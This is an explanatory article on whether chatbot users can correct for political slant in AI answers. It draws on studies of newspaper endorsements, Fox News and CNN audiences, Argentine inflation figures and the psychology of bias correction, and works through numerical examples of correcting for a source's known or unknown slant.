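# Can users correct for political slant in AI systems the way they correct for news outlets?

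## What correcting for a slanted source requires

Political slant in AI systems is the tendency of their answers to favour one political side. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Newspapers and broadcasters have slants too, often openly, and people who know which side an outlet takes can make some allowance for it. This is harder with chatbots because their makers present them as taking no side. According to the technology site Digital Trends, Google says it built Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is objective by default. The companies were responding to a Washington Post analysis that found clear political leanings in many of the systems. Ceren Budak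 of the University of Michigan School of Information, who studies how digital platforms shape political behaviour, would like companies to disclose the values that guide them, so that people know what kind of tool they are using.

Suppose a reader wants to know what a proposed tax credit for employers would do. Her newspaper, which has endorsed the party behind the proposal at every election she can remember, reports that the credit would add 20,000 jobs. She has read the paper for years and knows that its figures on such matters tend to be too high, so she can adjust this one downward. If a chatbot then gives her the same figure in an even, encyclopedic tone, with a sentence on what critics think, she does not know whether to adjust it or in which direction.

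*Slant* here means how far an answer or report favours one political side, through its claims, emphasis, wording, sources or omissions. The jobs figure would slant through a claim, but an answer can slant even when every sentence in it is true. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read summaries of two historical events. Those who read the default version from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then expressed more liberal opinions about the events than those who read the Wikipedia entries. Slant also doesn't require intent to mislead. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, a study of how people respond to automated corrections, separates trustworthiness, which concerns deliberate deceit, from bias, which concerns a skewed perspective. A user who has concluded that a chatbot isn't lying therefore still doesn't know how slanted it is.

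A source's *lean* is its average slant over many topics, as some test measures it. A newspaper with a strong lean can still publish an unslanted report on bridge repairs.

People who take a source "with a pinch of salt" may be either discounting it or correcting for its slant. *Discounting* means giving a source less weight because it may be slanted, whatever it reports. *Correcting* means adjusting a belief for the direction and size of the slant, so that the reader ends up believing what an unslanted source would have led them to believe. A reader can discount a source on suspicion alone, but correcting for it also requires an estimate of which way it slants and by how much. Overestimating the size of the slant leads to *overcorrection*, in which the reader's belief errs in the opposite direction or the reader rejects sound information along with the slant.

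### How slant gets into an AI answer

A language model learns first from text, and the political text in its training data is not evenly split between left and right. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the public training data of three models. Documents they classified as left-leaning were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as those they classified as right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data and in the models' answers correlated at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation does not prove that the text caused the answers, but it was present in most of the models before their developers had done anything to shape how they answer.

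That shaping is *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed small models through post-training and found that their stances on contested topics shifted very early, in ways that depended on the example conversations used. One widely used collection pushed a model strongly towards neutral answers, and another pushed towards supportive ones. A neutral manner can therefore itself come from the training data. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) studied the inner workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 and concluded that post-training gave the model a shallow neutrality but left its partisan structure intact. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since amplifying that structure sometimes produced left-leaning text where the researchers expected right-leaning text, and vice versa.

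Operators can also slant answers with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that users normally do not see. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok instructed it to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" ones if there was support for them. The Decoder reported that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions The New York Times had been asking it, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding by Bućan and colleagues that when an operator writes a persona into the system prompt, the persona, not the underlying model, determines the answer.

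Finally, many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the pages they retrieve have their own slants. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a public AI service in Iceland. Among the references that the researchers could match to a survey of news audiences, 57% went to outlets whose audiences lean right, though an audience's politics are only a rough guide to an outlet's content. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. AI systems also cite each other's work. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that by March 2026 they had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, about 356,000 times. It also notes early studies that found Grokipedia's framing further to the right than Wikipedia's.

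Of all this a user sees, at most, the links to retrieved pages.

### The conditions for correction

In a 1994 review, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for cases in which a person ends up with a judgment she doesn't want because of a mental process she did not notice or could not control. They argued that to undo it, she must be aware of the influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her responses to make the adjustment.

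Duane Wegener and Richard Petty included a similar list in their flexible correction model. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) give the model's conditions in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*. People must be motivated and able to look for a possible bias, find one, hold or form a theory of its direction and size, and be willing and able to adjust by that theory. Someone who fails at any step leaves the bias in place or replaces it with another error. The following sections cover how people correct for slant in news outlets, then how they can notice slant in AI answers, learn its direction and size, adjust for it, and check the result.

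Careful readers do not automatically do all this, according to the model, because even very thoughtful people are often unaware of what is swaying them. Petty and colleagues tested this on students at Ohio State University. The students first read an interview in which a speaker either praised them or called them less mature than students at the rival University of Michigan. They then read a speech by that speaker in favour of compulsory final-year exams. In the first experiment, with 120 students, those given no further instruction favoured the exams more when the likable speaker proposed them (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale). After the speech, the experimenters told other students not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, and these students favoured the exams slightly more when the dislikable speaker proposed them (0.23 against −0.07). Strong arguments were more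 persuasive than weak ones by about the same amount with or without the instruction. Weighing arguments is a separate task from removing a bias, so reading a chatbot's answer closely does not by itself correct for its slant.

The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct by instinct, because people adjust for the bias they believe in, even if it doesn't exist. Some of its 56 students had good reason to read closely, because the exams were to begin the next year. Without the instruction, the speaker made almost no difference to these close readers (9.00 for the likable speaker, 8.43 for the dislikable one), so they had almost nothing to correct. Close readers who got the instruction corrected anyway, and the dislikable speaker came out as more persuasive. The figures are rough, with about seven students to a group, but the direction fits the first experiment.

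People's beliefs about a bias also determine which way they adjust for it. In unpublished data that Petty and colleagues describe, listeners heard a persuasive message through static. The more listeners believed that static turns people against a speaker, the more favourably they rated the speaker and the message, apparently to compensate. Applied to politics, this means that a user who is wrong about which side a chatbot favours will make her belief less accurate by trying to correct it.

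Knowing which way a source slants doesn't tell a reader how much to correct for it. In Wilson and Brekke's survey of attempts to make people aware of an influence, excerpted on the economics site Econlib, awareness removed the influence in some studies, led people to adjust too little in some and too much in others, and had no effect in others. In priming, for example, people who have the idea of kindness in mind tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realise that the idea is there by accident, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as *less* kind than they would have without it. *Reactance to Transgressors*, a study of how severely authorities punish, attributes such overcorrection to the difficulty of estimating how large a bias is.

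Correction also requires willingness. Midway through the second Ohio State experiment, the University of Michigan beat Ohio State's undefeated football team. Students who took part after the defeat did not correct for the speaker, who had once worked at Michigan, even when the experimenters told them to, and they reported making little effort to set their feelings aside. Petty and colleagues suspected that people who strongly dislike a source can feel their dislike is justified and so see nothing to correct. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose between colours on the advice of sources with a stated reliability. Even sources that were right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, swayed their choices. Participants acknowledged this influence when asked, and reported more of it when more of the useless sources agreed with them. The researchers point out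 that being swayed did not significantly reduce accuracy in the task, so resisting may not have been worth the effort. Correcting for slant could similarly not be worth the effort for a user with a passing question about a tax credit.

### The arithmetic of an unknown slant

The part of the theory that concerns direction and size can be put in numbers. Every report the reader gets is a sum:

report = truth + slant + noise

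Truth is the real effect of the tax credit, slant is the push towards one side, and noise is honest error, which falls either way and changes from one report to the next. In this example, all figures are in thousands of jobs. Before reading anything, the reader's best guess is 0, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical spread of a quantity) of 10, so she thinks the odds are about two to one that the true figure lies between −10 and +10. The noise has an SD of 5. The report's figure is +20, and its true slant is +8.

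A reader who knows the slant subtracts it and has 12 left. Part of that 12 may be noise, so she moves only part of the way to it. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the right weight for the report is the variance of her prior guess divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise, where variance is the SD squared. Here the weight is 100/125, or 0.8, so her new estimate is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, with an SD of 4.5. An unslanted source with the same facts would have left her with the same estimate and the same uncertainty, so she has corrected in full. Chiang and Knight's model of how newspaper endorsements move voters also assumes that voters allow for a paper's known slant.

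Suppose instead that she thinks the source is neutral. She applies the weight of 0.8 to the whole 20 and gets 16, which is 6.4 too high. She is just as sure of this estimate and still takes its SD to be 4.5.

The third case is a wary chatbot user who suspects a slant but doesn't know its direction. For her, the slant has a mean of 0 and, say, an SD of 10. Because the mean is 0, she has nothing to subtract and can only treat the slant as more noise, which lowers the weight on the report to 100/225, or 0.44. Her estimate is 8.9, with a remaining SD of 7.5.

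At first sight 8.9 is a fine result, much nearer to 9.6 than 16 is. It is luck. Keep the facts and the noise as they were and let the source slant by 8 the other way, so that the report comes out at +4:

| What the reader believes about the slant | Estimate when the slant is +8 | Estimate when the slant is −8 | Uncertainty she feels (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows it exactly | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
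| She thinks there is none | 16 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| She suspects one, direction unknown | 8.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 |

In the second case, the wary reader is further off than the trusting one. Discounting pulls every report towards what she already believed, which helps only when the slant pushed the report away from that belief. Caution still helps on average. Over many questions with slants of this spread, the wary reader's typical error is 7.5, as she expects. The trusting reader believes her typical error is 4.5, but it is 9.2, hardly better than the 10 she would have had without reading anything.

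A reader who has the direction of a slant right can be quite wrong about its size and still gain by correcting for it. If the true slant is +8, assuming any slant between 0 and +16 brings her nearer to 9.6 than assuming none. If she assumes more than twice the true slant, or a slant in the wrong direction, she ends up further away than if she had made no correction.

Asking the same source again barely helps the wary reader. Repeated answers average out the noise but leave the slant, which is the same every time. Even with endless answers to the same question, her uncertainty falls only from 7.5 to 7.1, because she learns the exact sum of the true figure and the slant but not how much of it is slant. Sources with different slants could reduce her uncertainty further, which is the hope behind averaging several AI systems. Repetition leaves the trusting reader worse off, since she becomes certain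 of a figure that is 8 too high.

People often fail to correct for a slanted source as a wary reader would. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, participants' ratings responded no more to independent pieces of information than to repetitions of old ones. Warning participants that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests greatly reduced the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it.

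Reports on *different* questions help a reader learn a source's slant, as newspaper readers do over years. Suppose the wary reader sees one report on each of ten unrelated questions and the slant stays the same throughout. Variation in the true answers partly cancels out across the questions while the slant remains, so her uncertainty about the slant falls from an SD of 10 to 3.3. On an eleventh question, her uncertainty about the truth would have an SD of 5.2, not far from the 4.5 it would have if she knew the slant exactly. This works only if the slant holds steady from topic to topic, and within a single AI system it may not. Her own expectations must also be right on average, because she judges the slant against them. If they err towards her own party, she will mistake that error for the source's slant. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025)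 models people who judge sources by comparing reports with their own reasoning. In the model, small biases in that reasoning can produce large ideological differences in which sources people trust, and can leave people overconfident in their own reasoning.

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, worked out a general version of this problem. In their model a person's opinion mixes evidence with a perspective, meaning what the person believed before seeing any evidence. Someone who hears only the opinion faces noise with a variance of

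1/π + 1/(π²v)

where π is the precision of the source's evidence (precision is one divided by the variance) and v is the precision with which the listener knows the source's perspective. The term 1/π shrinks as the source becomes better informed. The term 1/(π²v) shrinks as the listener gets to know the source, and also as the source becomes better informed, since an informed source relies less on its perspective. How far the source's perspective lies from the listener's own appears nowhere in the formula. An extreme partisan costs the listener nothing so long as she knows how partisan he is.

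Listeners therefore have to choose between sources that are well informed and sources that they understand well. Sethi and Yildiz give the example of a forecaster, who may learn more from a polling firm with a familiar tilt in its methods than from one with larger samples and an unknown tilt. In the tax-credit example, the reader learns as much from a chatbot with a noise SD of 5 and an unknown slant with an SD of 10 as she does from a partisan newspaper whose slant she knows and whose noise has an SD of 11.2, more than twice the chatbot's.

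Being sure how slanted a source is doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes an exercise in which a news source receives an endless series of clues about whether A or B is true. Each clue has a three-in-four chance of being right. The source passes on every clue for A but misreports a fixed share of the clues for B as clues for A. The reader never doubts that this share is one half. If B is true and the source misreports more than about 69% of the clues for B, the reader ends up certain of A. A reader who assumed the source was honest would end up certain of A once the share passed one third. A rough idea of the slant therefore protects the reader over a wider range than assuming there is none, but beyond that range, further reading makes her more certain of the wrong answer.

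Readers who don't know a source's slant can discount what it says, but they can't correct for the slant. The two can look alike in an experiment. If a warning leads people to trust chatbots half as much, their opinions will shift less after a slanted answer, and an experiment that measures only the shift will count this as a success. But their opinions would also shift less after an accurate answer. The wary reader in the table moves less than the trusting one in both cases, to 8.9 instead of 16 in the first and to 1.8 instead of 3.2 in the second, but moving less brings her closer to 9.6 only in the first. From here on, the test for each study and remedy is whether the user ends up closer to the truth or only moves less.

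## How well people correct for slanted news outlets

Comparing chatbots with newspapers makes sense only if newspaper readers correct for slant. The best evidence that they do comes from endorsements, the editorials in which a paper recommends a candidate. Endorsements have dates, and many readers know which side a paper usually takes, so researchers can check whether opinion shifts after an endorsement and whether it shifts less when the endorsement was predictable.

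### What readers make of an endorsement

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used the National Annenberg Election Survey, which questioned hundreds of people a day in the months before each election and asked which newspaper they read most often. They then added the date and direction of each paper's endorsement. The combined data cover 32,014 voters, with 166 newspapers for 2000 and 212 for 2004. About 12% of the voters answered the survey after their paper's endorsement appeared. The study compares them with readers of the same paper who answered before it appeared, and allows for day-to-day swings in national opinion.

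In the study's model, a newspaper has better evidence than its readers about which candidate is more able, but it also has a side. It endorses the Democrat only if the evidence in his favour passes a threshold, p, which stands for the paper's editorial position. A paper on the left has a low p and needs little convincing. A paper on the right has a high p, so a Democrat needs strong evidence to win its endorsement. Readers don't see the evidence. They learn only that it passed the threshold, and the higher the threshold, the more that tells them. In SDs, the evidence that passes has an average strength of

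φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

where φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at p and Φ(p) is the share of the curve that lies below p. Knight and Chiang call this the credibility of a Democratic endorsement. The credibility of a Republican one is φ(p)/Φ(p).

| Editorial position p | Chance that the paper endorses the Democrat | Credibility if it does | Credibility if it endorses the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
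| −1 (left) | 84% | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +1 (right) | 16% | 1.53 | 0.29 |

How much a reader changes her view also depends on how unsure she was beforehand and how good the paper's evidence is, but in the model those factors scale every figure in the table by the same proportion.

A reader who corrects for a left-leaning newspaper's slant hardly moves when it endorses the Democrat, but moves about five times as far when it endorses the Republican. A reader who merely discounted the paper would give little weight to either endorsement. Over many elections, the correcting reader's movements cancel out. The paper backs the Democrat 84% of the time with a credibility of 0.29, and the Republican 16% of the time with a credibility of 1.53. Multiplying frequency by credibility gives 0.24 in both cases. If readers correct in full, a slanted paper can therefore inform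 them but can't, on average, push them towards its side.

Readers can adjust for slant in a newspaper's endorsement only if they know how likely the paper was to endorse each candidate. Knight and Chiang assume that readers know this, but had no data on what readers believed about their papers. The two economists had to estimate each paper's position themselves, using its owner and its readers' voting intentions before the endorsement. They estimated that in 2000 The New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore, the Democrat, and The Dallas Morning News had a 17% chance.

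| Newspaper | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Endorsed in 2000 | Readers who switched to the endorsed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| The Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| The Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| The Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

The five figures in the last column all come from one estimate rather than separate measurements. Knight and Chiang used all the papers together to estimate a shift of 2.9 percentage points in voting intentions for each unit of credibility, then multiplied it by the credibility of each paper's endorsement. The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore had a credibility of about 1.06, which gives the 3.1%.

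The study tested whether readers allow for a paper's side by comparing the effect of credibility with that of an endorsement itself. In a calculation without credibility, an endorsement moved readers by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the calculation included both, credibility accounted for the whole effect, and the estimate for the endorsement itself was −2.0 points, give or take 3.3. Full correction would produce this pattern. But the margin of error also allows a positive effect of about a point, which would mean that slanted papers do gain something for their side.

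Another possible reason predictable endorsements move few people is that most readers of a left-leaning paper already support the Democrat, leaving few to persuade. Knight and Chiang therefore repeated the analysis with moderate voters only, and the effect grew to 5.1 points per unit of credibility. But the 2000 election alone showed no significant effect, and the overall effect lost significance when they estimated a paper's position from the politics of its whole market instead of its own readers.

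Endorsements are about the easiest kind of slant to correct for. Readers know that an endorsement is opinion, it usually goes to one of two candidates, and anyone familiar with the paper can tell whether the choice is surprising. Slant in the news pages is harder to judge because readers don't know which other stories the paper could have printed.

### Official figures that everyone distrusted

People in Argentina corrected for slanted inflation figures. From 2007 to 2015 the government published figures that were too low, and the manipulation was widely known. *Learning from potentially-biased statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) used survey data and experiments to examine how households responded. Households used the figures without taking them at face value. They reacted much like people who weigh each new figure by what they know about its source, as a Bayesian model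 predicts.

A figure with a known slant is still useful. If the official inflation rate is 10% and a shopper believes the government understates it by 15 percentage points, she can estimate the true rate at about 25%. If the official rate then rises to 12%, she can infer that inflation has probably gone up, even though she believes neither number. She would miss the rise if she ignored the statistics.

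Circumstances made it much easier for Argentines to correct the official inflation rate. A government has an obvious motive to understate inflation, so people knew the direction of the slant. The slant was in a single number, which they could correct by adding to it. They also bought groceries every week and could compare the official rate with the prices they paid. Even so, Cavallo and colleagues found that expectations responded more when inflation rose than when it fell.

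### Slanted coverage still moves people

If people corrected fully for slanted coverage, their views would not, on average, move towards those of the outlet they follow. The spread of Fox News in the United States is a large test of this. The conservative channel started in October 1996, and by 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the towns with cable in a sample of 28 states. Availability depended largely on when the local cable company had signed a contract with Fox, so some towns had the channel while others with similar politics did not.

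In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared election results in 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The Fox towns had not been moving to the right any faster before the channel existed. Only a minority of people in those towns watched Fox, so the effect on each viewer must have been larger. Fox persuaded 3 to 8% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican if the audience includes everyone who remembered watching in the past week, or 11 to 28% if it includes only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour in a week.

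This doesn't prove that viewers were careless. Fox was new, and a sensible viewer who didn't yet know its lean would have attributed its praise of George W. Bush partly to the channel and partly to Bush. The effect should have faded as viewers got to know the channel, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found that it was, if anything, larger by 2004, when Fox's conservative lean was widely known. They acknowledge that a growing audience could explain the increase, but they found no sign of the decline that full correction would bring.

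Voting data can't show whether Fox made its viewers' beliefs less accurate. Some researchers argue that the other channels leaned left. If so, Fox might have offset their slant for some viewers, but the study's design works equally well whether or not they leaned left. Part of the Republican gain also came from higher turnout rather than changed minds. Still, Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox barely covered. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret this as a general shift in political outlook, which is hard to explain by viewers learning facts about particular candidates.

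A newspaper experiment produced a more puzzling result. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, recruited 3,347 households that received neither The Washington Post, which leans left, nor The Washington Times, which leans right. They randomly assigned the households to get ten free weeks of the Post, ten free weeks of the Times, or nothing. The papers' front pages differed plainly. On 18 October the Times ran the headline "No tears for Saddam in Iraq", while the Post ran "Iraqis Say Airstrikes Kill Many Civilians".

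The researchers interviewed 1,081 people after the election. Among those who had voted, the Post raised support for the Democratic candidate by 11.2 percentage points and the Times raised it by 7.4 points, although the Times estimate was only marginally significant. One explanation is that the news itself was bad for Republicans that autumn. Both papers reported on war casualties and a failed Supreme Court nomination, and readers may have absorbed this shared news while correcting for each paper's slant. But neither paper improved people's answers to factual questions about recent news, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference between the papers of less than 8.6 points. Gerber and colleagues found good evidence that reading a newspaper affects voters, but very little evidence about the effect of its slant.

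The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied what viewers take from a slanted channel by paying some Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. Their 763 participants were mostly strong conservatives who watched an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). The researchers offered 304 of them $15 an hour to switch, and the other 459 carried on as before (*Changing the channel*, Yale Alumni Magazine). The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The researchers used quizzes on the programmes to check that they were watching, and told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that paid viewers answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

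These viewers had good reason to discount CNN, since they disliked it and Donald Trump had been attacking it for years, but they still learned from it. After the month, they were less likely than the others to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies. They rated Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of warmth towards a politician, but the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

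The paid viewers' opinion of Fox got worse, but their opinion of CNN didn't improve. They disagreed more, by 0.20 SD, with the statement "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it." After years of watching Fox for hours a week, they were learning from a rival channel something they had needed to know all along to correct for Fox's slant.

Moving towards CNN's view did not always make participants more accurate. Broockman and Kalla found that both networks practised "partisan coverage filtering", their term for a network's habit of reporting what suits its side. The journalism review CJR quotes Kalla as saying that Fox covered the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about fifteen times more than CNN did. Some changes in belief, such as the one about postal votes, moved people away from a falsehood, but others concerned questions with no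 correct answer, such as which issues are important. Lempinen reports that two months later the participants had mostly returned to Fox and to their old opinions. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version that the Journal of Politics published in 2025, reports that participants learned and changed their attitudes only on topics that CNN had covered.

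### Seeing slant where there is none

People can also go wrong by correcting for a slant that isn't there. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) describes an experiment in which pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched the same television reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Each group thought the reports and the people responsible for them were biased against its side. Researchers have since found this *hostile media effect* in coverage of many other subjects.

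Vallone and colleagues traced the hostile media effect, in which partisans on both sides see the same coverage as biased against them, to two causes. Partisans judged fairness against what they believed the facts to be, so those who thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured their side saw an even-handed report as distorted. The two sides also noticed and remembered different things, and each recalled more criticism of itself than the other side did.

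This is worse for correction than missing the slant altogether. Take the tax credit for employers again, and suppose a perfectly unslanted paper reports 12,000 new jobs. A supporter who thinks the paper is hostile to the credit and understates every such figure by 8,000 adds 8,000 jobs. An opponent who thinks it favours the credit and overstates them by 8,000 subtracts the same number. By the arithmetic of the previous section, the supporter ends up believing the credit created 16,000 jobs and the opponent 3,200, while an accurate reader would have settled on 9,600. The Beirut experiment didn't test for this error, because it measured how biased viewers thought the reports were and not what they came to believe about the massacre. But people who adjust according to their own theory of a bias, as the students at Ohio State did, would make it.

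Familiarity with an outlet can reduce such errors, but people tend to avoid outlets they distrust. Erik Peterson and Ali Kagalwala linked survey answers to web browsing records and found that people were hostile to the other party's news sources even though they rarely visited them. In three survey experiments, showing people nonpolitical or politically neutral stories from these sources reduced the hostility. The participants' low opinion had rested partly on a stereotype of what such outlets publish. A reader with that stereotype probably knows which way the outlet slants but overestimates how much, and so may overcorrect.

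An outlet's name alone can affect how people judge an article. In 2018 the polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation, an American charity that supports journalism, ran an experimental news site that showed people the same articles but hid the publishers' names from some of them. On average, people trusted the articles more when they couldn't see the name. This may be evidence of prejudice, as is sometimes claimed, but hiding a partisan outlet's name may also have removed a warning that readers need to correct for its slant. Trust ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to compare readers' beliefs with the facts.

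### What the outlet left out

Much of the slant in the studies above came from omission. Fox viewers missed stories that CNN viewers saw, and vice versa. Omission is harder to correct for than exaggeration, because people have to adjust for material they have never seen.

Suppose that economists' forecasts of the tax credit's effect follow a bell curve around 12,000 jobs, with an SD of 5,000, and that a newspaper reports only the forecasts above 12,000. The average of the upper half of a bell curve is 0.80 SDs above the middle, the same 0.80 as for the neutral paper's endorsement, so the published forecasts average 16,000. Each forecast is genuine, so a reader who checked them all would find nothing wrong. To recover the original average of 12,000, she would have to know that the paper had left forecasts out, which ones, and how widely the full set was spread.

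Many people don't try to correct for a slanted selection of information, even when they have the information they need to do so. The economist Benjamin Enke tested this in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) by asking participants to estimate an average from a selection of numbers that tended to agree with their first impression. A substantial share just averaged the numbers they saw, an error economists call *selection neglect*. In many cases they seem not to have thought of the missing numbers at all, and this happened more often when the problem was more complex.

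In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found a similar error in a two-player game. One player knew a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. Since the first player earned more when the guess was high, the second should have taken silence as a sign of a low number. Guessers made some allowance for this but not enough, and tended to guess too high. They made this mistake less when they were repeatedly told the true number after guessing. Readers of political news seldom get similar feedback about which stories their outlet chose not to run.

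If this carries over from the laboratory to the news, then suspecting a source is not enough to correct for its slant. Such suspicion is common. *Beyond partisan filters* cites a 2020 Pew Research Center poll in which 67% of Americans thought that even their preferred news sources presented the facts with a partisan slant. A regular Fox or CNN viewer can hold that view without knowing what the channel left out.

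### How readers learn an outlet's lean

Readers who correct for an outlet's lean learn much of what they know about it from the outlet's record. A newspaper keeps its name for decades, so a reader who has seen it back the same party at four elections can guess what it will do at the fifth. Knight and Chiang also estimated each paper's editorial position from its presidential endorsements since 1960. The effect of credibility was about the same size as before, and it was larger for papers with more than five endorsements on record. That second result comes from only 6,457 voters, but it is what one would expect if a long record makes a paper's side easier to know.

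Editorials also help, because a paper states its opinions openly in them. The news pages may slant differently, but the editorials at least suggest the likely direction. An outlet's owner and audience are further clues. In Knight and Chiang's data, the politics of a paper's readers strongly predicted whom it would endorse, and papers owned by certain companies, including Gannett and Knight Ridder, were more likely to endorse Democrats. A local resident would know some of this without any statistics.

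Rivals publish what an outlet leaves out, which people can't learn from the outlet's own record. The viewers paid to watch CNN changed their minds about Fox only after they had seen stories that Fox had skipped. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's data, the arrival of Fox also had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Viewers there may have had more to compare it with, or may have watched it less. Rivals also give an outlet a reputation by reporting its mistakes and accusing it of bias. Reputation is a less reliable guide because much of it comes from political opponents. Trump, for example, wasn't trying to measure CNN's lean when he attacked it.

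Readers interpret all these clues using their own political judgment. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, people judge sources by their own reasoning, which they don't know is slightly biased. The more closely a source's reports match their own views over time, the more accurate they think the source is.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows the problem. Suppose a conservative reader's own views have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, and also 0.1 with whatever conservatives would like to be true. The truth favours neither side. She follows three outlets: one that always reports the truth, one that mixes it equally with the conservative position, and one that mixes it equally with the liberal position.

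| Outlet | Correlation with the truth | Match with her own views if they are mostly guesswork | Match if they are well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Half conservative | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Half liberal | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

When her views are mostly guesswork, she trusts the conservative outlet more than the truthful one. She also concludes that the liberal outlet is worthless, though it is as accurate as the conservative one. In the last column, where her views have the same small bias but correlate with the truth at 0.7, she trusts the truthful outlet most. The bias does the most damage on subjects she knows little about, where she most needs the news.

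In the model, the usual advice to read more widely may not help. Gentzkow and colleagues show that people can disagree about as much when they follow sources from all sides as when they follow only sources on their own side, because they judge every additional source by the same biased standard. But when everyone follows the same unbiased source, disagreement generally stays small, even among people with biased views. The model assumes that people otherwise reason perfectly, so it shows how trust could go wrong, not how often it does. The results do fit another Pew survey that the economists cite, in which 75% of conservative Republicans trusted Fox News for political information and 77% of liberal Democrats distrusted it.

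Correction for slanted news is therefore real but partial. Readers of endorsements and Argentine households came fairly close to full correction, but Fox viewers fell well short of it. Where people do correct, they rely on cues that lie mostly outside the report they are reading:

- a stable name, which lets them build up experience of the outlet over years
- editorials and endorsements in which the outlet openly takes a side
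- an owner, an audience or an obvious motive that suggests the direction of the slant
- rivals that cover the same events and publish what the outlet omits
- a check of their own, such as the prices at the supermarket

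## Whether users notice slant in AI answers, and what it does when they do not

Chatbot users have few of the cues that newspaper readers use to judge slant. A chatbot has no editorial page, and its makers say it takes no side. Users mostly have to detect slant from the answers, and how hard they look for it depends partly on what they expect.

### What people expect of chatbots

More than half of Americans "almost never" trust chatbots for political information, according to an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans get and trust political information*). In the survey, 12% trusted chatbots at least most of the time, compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media.

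Distrust of chatbots doesn't follow party lines. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with about a quarter of Republicans, but only about one person in ten in either party trusted chatbots. If people saw chatbots as favoring one party, supporters of the other would presumably trust them less. Many people are therefore like the wary reader of the tax-credit report, who suspects the source but can't say which way it slants. The survey didn't ask why people distrusted chatbots, though, so some may have had reasons other than slant.

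In an international survey, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. Trust and use probably increase each other. Whatever the cause, people who read chatbots' answers are less suspicious of them than the low averages suggest. About a fifth of Shin's respondents had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

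Users know that chatbots make mistakes. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 24% of people who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Users can catch an error such as a wrong polling date by looking it up. But checking facts may not reveal slant, because an answer can be accurate and still give one side's best argument and the other side's weakest.

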